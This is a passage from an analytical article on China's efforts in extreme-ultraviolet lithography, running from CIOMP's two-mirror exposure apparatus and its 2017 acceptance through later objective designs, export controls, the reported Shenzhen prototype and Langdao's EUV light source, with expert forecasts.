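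More light also heats the mirrors more, because they absorb a good part of what reaches them, and they warp as they warm up. Li Yanqiu, who led the 2023 review, calculated in 2003 that at 80 wafers an hour, heating would add 0.7 nm to the RMS wavefront error of a six-mirror objective with an NA of 0.25. That is almost as much as the total error allowed for CIOMP's objective. Designers can correct part of this with measures such as cooling channels or mirrors that change shape. A small static apparatus can largely avoid the problem by using little light.

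### The acceptance meeting

The office that managed the 02 Special Project organised the meeting. The experts called the project an important step for Chinese EUV lithography. Shen does not name them or describe any criticism, and the officials he quotes had close ties to the work.

Jin Chunshui said the team had created a relatively complete platform for developing exposure optics and had greatly improved China's core EUV optical technology. That is a fair description, since he was referring to the optics and did not claim a working scanner. Li and colleagues call the apparatus a platform for verifying key technologies and testing processes, which is how American researchers used the MET. Jin also complained of a severe foreign technology blockade, which would help explain why the team had to develop its own polishing and measurement methods.

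Jia Ping, CIOMP's director, wanted the state to keep providing steady funding. He argued that the project's timing and technical difficulty put it in a window of opportunity, and hoped follow-up support would help the partners achieve better results. His institute stood to receive the money, but the request was reasonable. The project had trained a stable team and built specialised equipment, and China could easily lose the benefit of both if the work stopped.

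Cao Jianlin, a former vice minister of science and technology, headed the programme's lithography-machine effort. He is apparently the Cao who worked with Jin on the soft X-ray design of 2000. Cao said China had acquired a basic ability to develop lithography technology and was moving towards industrial use, so a 30-year-old "Chinese lithography dream" was gradually coming true. He was referring to lithography as a whole, including the scanners using 193 nm light. His assessment was optimistic for EUV, since the EUV apparatus had two mirrors and printed stationary patches.

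Ye Tianchun, the programme's chief technologist, also directed the Institute of Microelectronics, one of the project's partners. He praised the Changchun team as the programme's most dependable and said it had the hardest tasks. He also pointed out that the basis for large-scale EUV production now existed abroad. In March 2017, three months before the meeting, the society that runs the main lithography conference had listed new ASML equipment and eight EUV programmes at Intel among the conference's highlights (SPIE, 2017). Ye advised keeping future industrial needs in view and concentrating on the core technologies China had to master and on areas where it might find something new. None of the speakers Shen quotes announced a successor project or a date for a Chinese EUV scanner.

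## China's EUV efforts after the project, 2017 to 2026

In 2017, the year of the project's acceptance, China began work on the optics of a full-size EUV scanner. According to the preface of Li's book on lithography optics, the country started designing and developing EUV objectives and illumination systems with NAs of 0.33 and 0.55. ASML's standard EUV scanners have an NA of 0.33, and its newest "high-NA" machines have an NA of 0.55.

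This work plausibly continued CIOMP's project, since the subject and timing fit, but no public account calls it a successor. The grant numbers suggest that the same programme funded it. Li and colleagues acknowledge national major-project grant 2017ZX02101006-001, and a CIOMP group acknowledges grant 2018ZX02102002. Both numbers contain "ZX02", as does the number of the 2008 grant that supported Beijing Institute of Technology's review of measuring methods.

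Jin Chunshui and Wang Liping co-wrote *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography Objective Design Based on Grouping and Graphical User Interface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2015), which presented a production-type objective while the two-mirror project was still running. They also co-wrote *Design of off-axis multi-reflective optical system based on particle swarm optimization* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which lists the 2018 grant as funding. The leader of the old project had therefore moved on to six-mirror optics with new state money.

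### Objectives on paper

Ordinary design software improves a starting layout step by step and usually stops at the nearest good solution, so a poor starting layout leads to a poor objective. To find a better one, Wu and colleagues split the six mirrors into a group of four near the mask and a pair near the wafer, and described the whole layout with 16 numbers. They scored each layout by adding up the five basic aberrations and penalties for practical faults, such as a mirror blocking the light.

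A particle swarm algorithm then searched for the layout with the lowest score. It tries many layouts at once, moving each one towards the best version of itself so far and the best layout found by any of them. Ordinary optimisation then refined the best layout in small steps, to keep it close to its starting point. The final design has an NA of 0.33 and a wavefront error better than 1/80 of the wavelength, or 0.17 nm.

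Li and colleagues list similar results from CIOMP and from their own group at Beijing Institute of Technology (BIT):

| Design | NA | Image field | Calculated wavefront error | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIOMP, 2015 | 0.33 | 26 × 2 mm | under 0.36 nm | under 1.5 nm |
| CIOMP, 2020 | 0.33 | 26 × 2 mm | under 0.19 nm | under 1 nm |
| BIT, 2022 | 0.33 | 26 × 2 mm | under 0.2 nm | under 0.25 nm |
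| CIOMP, 2021 | 0.55 | 26 × 0.5 mm | under 0.42 nm | under 2 nm |
| BIT, 2021 | 0.55 | 26 × 1.5 mm | under 0.85 nm | under 0.9 nm |

The designs with an NA of 0.55 are anamorphic, which means they shrink the pattern eightfold in the scan direction and fourfold across it. This keeps the light closer to perpendicular at the mask, where a wider cone of light would lengthen the shadows.

None of these objectives is known to have been built. The figures are for perfect mirrors in perfect positions, whereas the 0.2 nm limit for ASML's recent scanners applies to mirrors that Zeiss has made and mounted. If six mirrors shared an error of 0.2 nm equally, each surface could be off by only 0.04 nm, between a seventh and a sixth of the error allowed in CIOMP's two-mirror objective.

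Li Yanqiu's group simulated how small manufacturing and assembly errors would affect objectives with an NA of 0.33 if some mirrors could move to compensate. In 2015 it calculated a 97.7% probability that the wavefront error would stay below 1 nm, and a 2022 analysis lowered that figure to 0.6 nm. This is still three times ASML's limit, although the result depends on the errors the group assumed. Li and colleagues consider Chinese optical design to be at an advanced international level, comparable with published foreign work. That seems fair, but foreign manufacturers publish little of their best work, and polishing the mirrors is harder than designing the optics.

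### Export controls

Domestic optics mattered more once it was clear that China could not buy ASML's EUV scanners. The United States began pressing the Netherlands to block their sale in 2018. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, was due to receive the country's first in 2019, but American pressure stopped the shipment, according to Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*. The United States widened its own export controls in 2022. ASML told Reuters that it had never sold an EUV system to a customer in China (*Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power*, 2025).

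Chinese factories instead use deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, whose best models work at 193 nm. They print details finer than one exposure allows by dividing a layer's pattern among several exposures, which takes longer, costs more and makes misalignment more likely. SMIC makes 7 nm chips this way, but Ahn Ki-hyun of the Korea Semiconductor Industry Association calls EUV "effectively indispensable" below that node. The leading AI processors, such as Nvidia's, come from factories with EUV scanners. According to Reuters' sources, the controls have limited Huawei's output of advanced chips.

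### The Shenzhen prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had secretly built a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen, finishing it in early 2025. The machine nearly fills a factory floor. It is many times larger than an ASML scanner because the builders, after failing to match ASML's size, enlarged it to get more power. It produced EUV light and was being tested, but had not made a working chip.

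The account depends mainly on two unnamed people with knowledge of the project. They said that former ASML engineers built the machine by reverse-engineering the company's scanners, and that the effort could hardly have succeeded without these engineers. Some were born in China and had recently retired. Recruits received identity cards with false names that they had to use at work.

The team salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought other parts second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the final buyer. Two sources said the prototype also contained export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Around 100 recent graduates took apart and reassembled EUV and DUV components while a camera at each desk recorded their work.

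Huawei coordinated thousands of engineers across a network of companies and state institutes. None of the 2008 project's named partners was a company. Huawei designs chips, works with the factories that make them and uses them in its phones, so it can connect a toolmaker with its future users.

CIOMP worked on the prototype's optics. One of Reuters' sources said the institute had achieved a breakthrough in "integrating extreme-ultraviolet light into the prototype's optical system", which got the machine working in early 2025. The optics still needed significant refinement. The sources said the prototype lagged behind ASML's machines mainly because optics like Zeiss's were difficult to obtain.

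The wording does not specify what CIOMP did. It could have made the mirrors, aligned them, or built the illumination system that receives light from the source. All three would draw on skills from the 02 Special Project, so experience from that project plausibly contributed to the prototype. It is unknown whether anyone from Jin's team took part, whether the prototype contains anything developed for the earlier apparatus, or whether all its mirrors are Chinese. CIOMP did not answer Reuters' questions and appears to have made no public statement about the machine since. In March 2025 it was recruiting lithography researchers with doctorates, offering "uncapped" salaries and research grants of up to 4 million yuan (about $560,000).

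Another partner from 2008, the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics, recruited Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology. Lin's team filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months. The patents show that the institute stayed in the field, but they are weak evidence that its later work built on the Changchun project, because at least some of the expertise came from ASML.

The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the work thought 2030 was more realistic. Some later reports changed the 2028 goal to mass production, which is a much stronger claim. A laboratory can make a few working chips on a slow machine and discard most of what it prints, but a factory needs speed and a high share of working chips to stay in business.

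### News from 2026

WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reports that Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, told journalists that Chinese EUV lithography was in development. He gave no timetable. In March, leaders of the Chinese chip industry had called for a national effort to create a domestic equivalent of ASML within five years, according to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication.

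Levi Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, wrote in July that China had begun producing immersion DUV scanners, which have water between the lens and the wafer, and was moving towards limited commercial use. In September the Financial Times reported that SMIC and Huawei were testing an advanced DUV machine that the Shanghai company Yuliangsheng had helped develop. The machine's projection lenses came from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, summarises the report but had not independently confirmed it.

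China's best DUV machine still uses foreign lenses, which suggests that China has a long way to go on EUV, where the mirrors have to be far more accurate. But there may be a more practical reason for using foreign lenses. With a proven objective in place, engineers can test their stages, sensors and software without wondering whether the optics are at fault, and replace the lenses later.

Nikkei Asia's sources say that Huawei, Yuliangsheng and the toolmaker SiCarrier ultimately want to build an EUV scanner too. Huawei denies any affiliation with SiCarrier. Yuliangsheng receives staff and technical help from "several top research institutes", but Nikkei Asia does not name them, so it is unknown whether CIOMP is one of them.

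### Langdao's light source

In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source in Shanghai. The company was founded in 2024 and grew out of a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. Tsinghua was not a partner in the Changchun project, and the company has no known link to it.

Langdao's source uses a laser to create a plasma, as ASML's does. The company's product page lists a 1,000 W laser, more than 15 W of EUV light and over 100 hours of continuous running, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai*. EconoTimes could not confirm that the model on the page was the one on display. Exhibition staff estimated that mass production was three to five years away. Levi Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*,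 names output power and long-term stability as the main obstacles.

The company also says that 90% of the source is domestic. That figure depends on whether the company counts parts or their value, and the remaining 10% could include the components that are hardest to replace.

ASML is far ahead in EUV source power. *High-power EUV light sources (>500w) for high throughput in next-generation EUV lithography* (Hummler, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) described a source of over 500 W for the company's NXE:3800E scanner. By February 2026, ASML's strongest industrial source produced 600 W, and the company had demonstrated 1,000 W, according to *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026). To reach 1,000 W, its engineers raised the number of tin droplets from 60,000 to 100,000 a second, used stronger laser pulses and reshaped each droplet before the main pulse hit it.

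Langdao's source produces 15 W of EUV light, a fortieth of ASML's 600 W. It converts 1.5% of the laser's power into EUV light, and at that efficiency a 600 W source would need a 40,000 W laser. More power also means more heat and more tin debris, so the company can't simply scale up its present design.

TechSpot reports that ASML's latest production scanners process about 220 wafers an hour with a 600 W light source. If exposure took up all of that time, the same scanner would process five or six an hour with 15 W. Some of the time is spent moving and measuring wafers, so the real number might be closer to ten. ASML expects to exceed 330 wafers an hour with 1,000 W before 2030.

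Langdao's product page calls the 15 W source "low-power", but a laboratory could still use it to test resists, inspect masks or run a small exposure tool like CIOMP's. TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* objects to calling such a device a lithography tool. However, it discusses an earlier Chinese source of a different type, which it considers about 20 times too weak and comparable to Western technology from 15 years before.

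### From parts to a scanner

Even with a powerful source and a perfect objective, China would still have to build most of a scanner, including the illumination system between the source and the mask. That system must keep variation in brightness across the mask below 1%, although the plasma is uneven.

Modern systems do this with two arrays of small mirrors. Each mirror in the first array sends part of the beam to a partner in the second, and further mirrors overlap all the parts at the mask, which averages out the bright and dark spots. The operator can also tilt the small mirrors to choose different partners, which changes the angles at which light reaches the mask. Some patterns print finer at certain angles, so adjusting the angles is one way to lower k1. Li Yanqiu's group has developed several such systems with a calculated uniformity of 99%, but these too are only designs.

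In ASML's machine, the stage positions the wafer to within less than a nanometre and checks and corrects its position 20,000 times a second, while the mask accelerates back and forth above it. The machine operates in a vacuum with a little hydrogen, which helps keep tin and carbon off the mirrors. The mask needs a pellicle, a membrane thin enough for EUV light to pass through twice, to protect it from stray particles.

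No single team understands every part of an EUV machine. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told Nikkei Asia that people who worked on the light source often "don't know at all" how the optics work. ASML can rely on suppliers such as Zeiss, which says the optics for a high-NA machine took 25 years of collaboration and contain about 65,000 parts.

China has had this problem with simpler machines. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment has developed scanners for the 90 nm node, but an executive at another toolmaker told Nikkei Asia that one customer's machine still didn't work properly after a year in the factory. This is a single second-hand account, but it is consistent with Chinese chipmakers' limited use of the company's scanners.

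### How close is China?

Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, thinks China could demonstrate an EUV system once but is unlikely to have one for high-volume production within a decade. In The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026), he points out that Nikon and Canon, which once dominated lithography, never mastered EUV. He considers optics one of the biggest hurdles and says controlling particles and hydrogen inside the machine takes decades of experience.

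Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer who works for the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that a Chinese EUV machine was "technically feasible" and only a question of time, because commercial EUV already exists and China isn't "starting from zero". The Shenzhen team knows which approach worked and employs people who helped make it work, whereas Nikon had to choose between approaches without knowing whether any would. Koch said the light source would still have to be powerful, reliable and clean enough, but Reuters gives no figures for any of these.

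ASML took 18 years to get from its first working prototype in 2001 to commercial chips made with its EUV scanners in 2019. If China took half as long from its 2025 prototype, it would reach that point in 2034. The comparison is crude, but it shows how Ahn's forecast and the hopes in Shenzhen can both be right, because the team could make a working chip by 2030 and still need several more years to supply a factory.

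After Langdao's exhibition, Ahn suggested in Jo (2026), *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, that China may publicise its prototypes to persuade the United States and its allies that export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, said that state-funded projects also have to show results, and that a prototype in the news attracts more money. Ahn compared Langdao's source with the work of Esol, a Korean company that makes EUV sources for inspection. He said Korea could truthfully announce that Esol had produced EUV light and printed a pattern, but that this would mean little for chip production.

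Kim's point also applies to the Changchun project, whose director used the acceptance to ask for more funding. But having a motive to publicize a result doesn't make the result false. Neither expert's explanation fits the Shenzhen prototype, because its builders tried to hide it.

Ahn also recalls that China attracted attention some years ago with a scanner using 193 nm light, but he has not yet heard of its use in mass production. The DUV machines of 2026 may reach that stage, but so far the reports describe tests and limited deployment.

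China's EUV effort benefits from state funding and from domestic chipmakers' willingness to put up with poor tools. The third phase of the national chip investment fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion) and concentrates on the lithography supply chain. Nikkei Asia found that SMIC and the memory maker CXMT kept testing domestic equipment even after its faults had lost them a significant share of their output. They also give Chinese suppliers data from their foreign machines, which the suppliers use to tune their own.

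SMIC can't buy ASML's EUV scanners, so it would compare a Chinese EUV machine with the cost of repeated DUV exposures. It might therefore accept a scanner that handled 50 wafers an hour, which ASML's customers would not buy. Didier Scemama, an analyst at BofA Global Research, expects China to make some progress in five, ten or fifteen years. He thinks the result is highly unlikely to compete with ASML's machines but would be "good enough for China".
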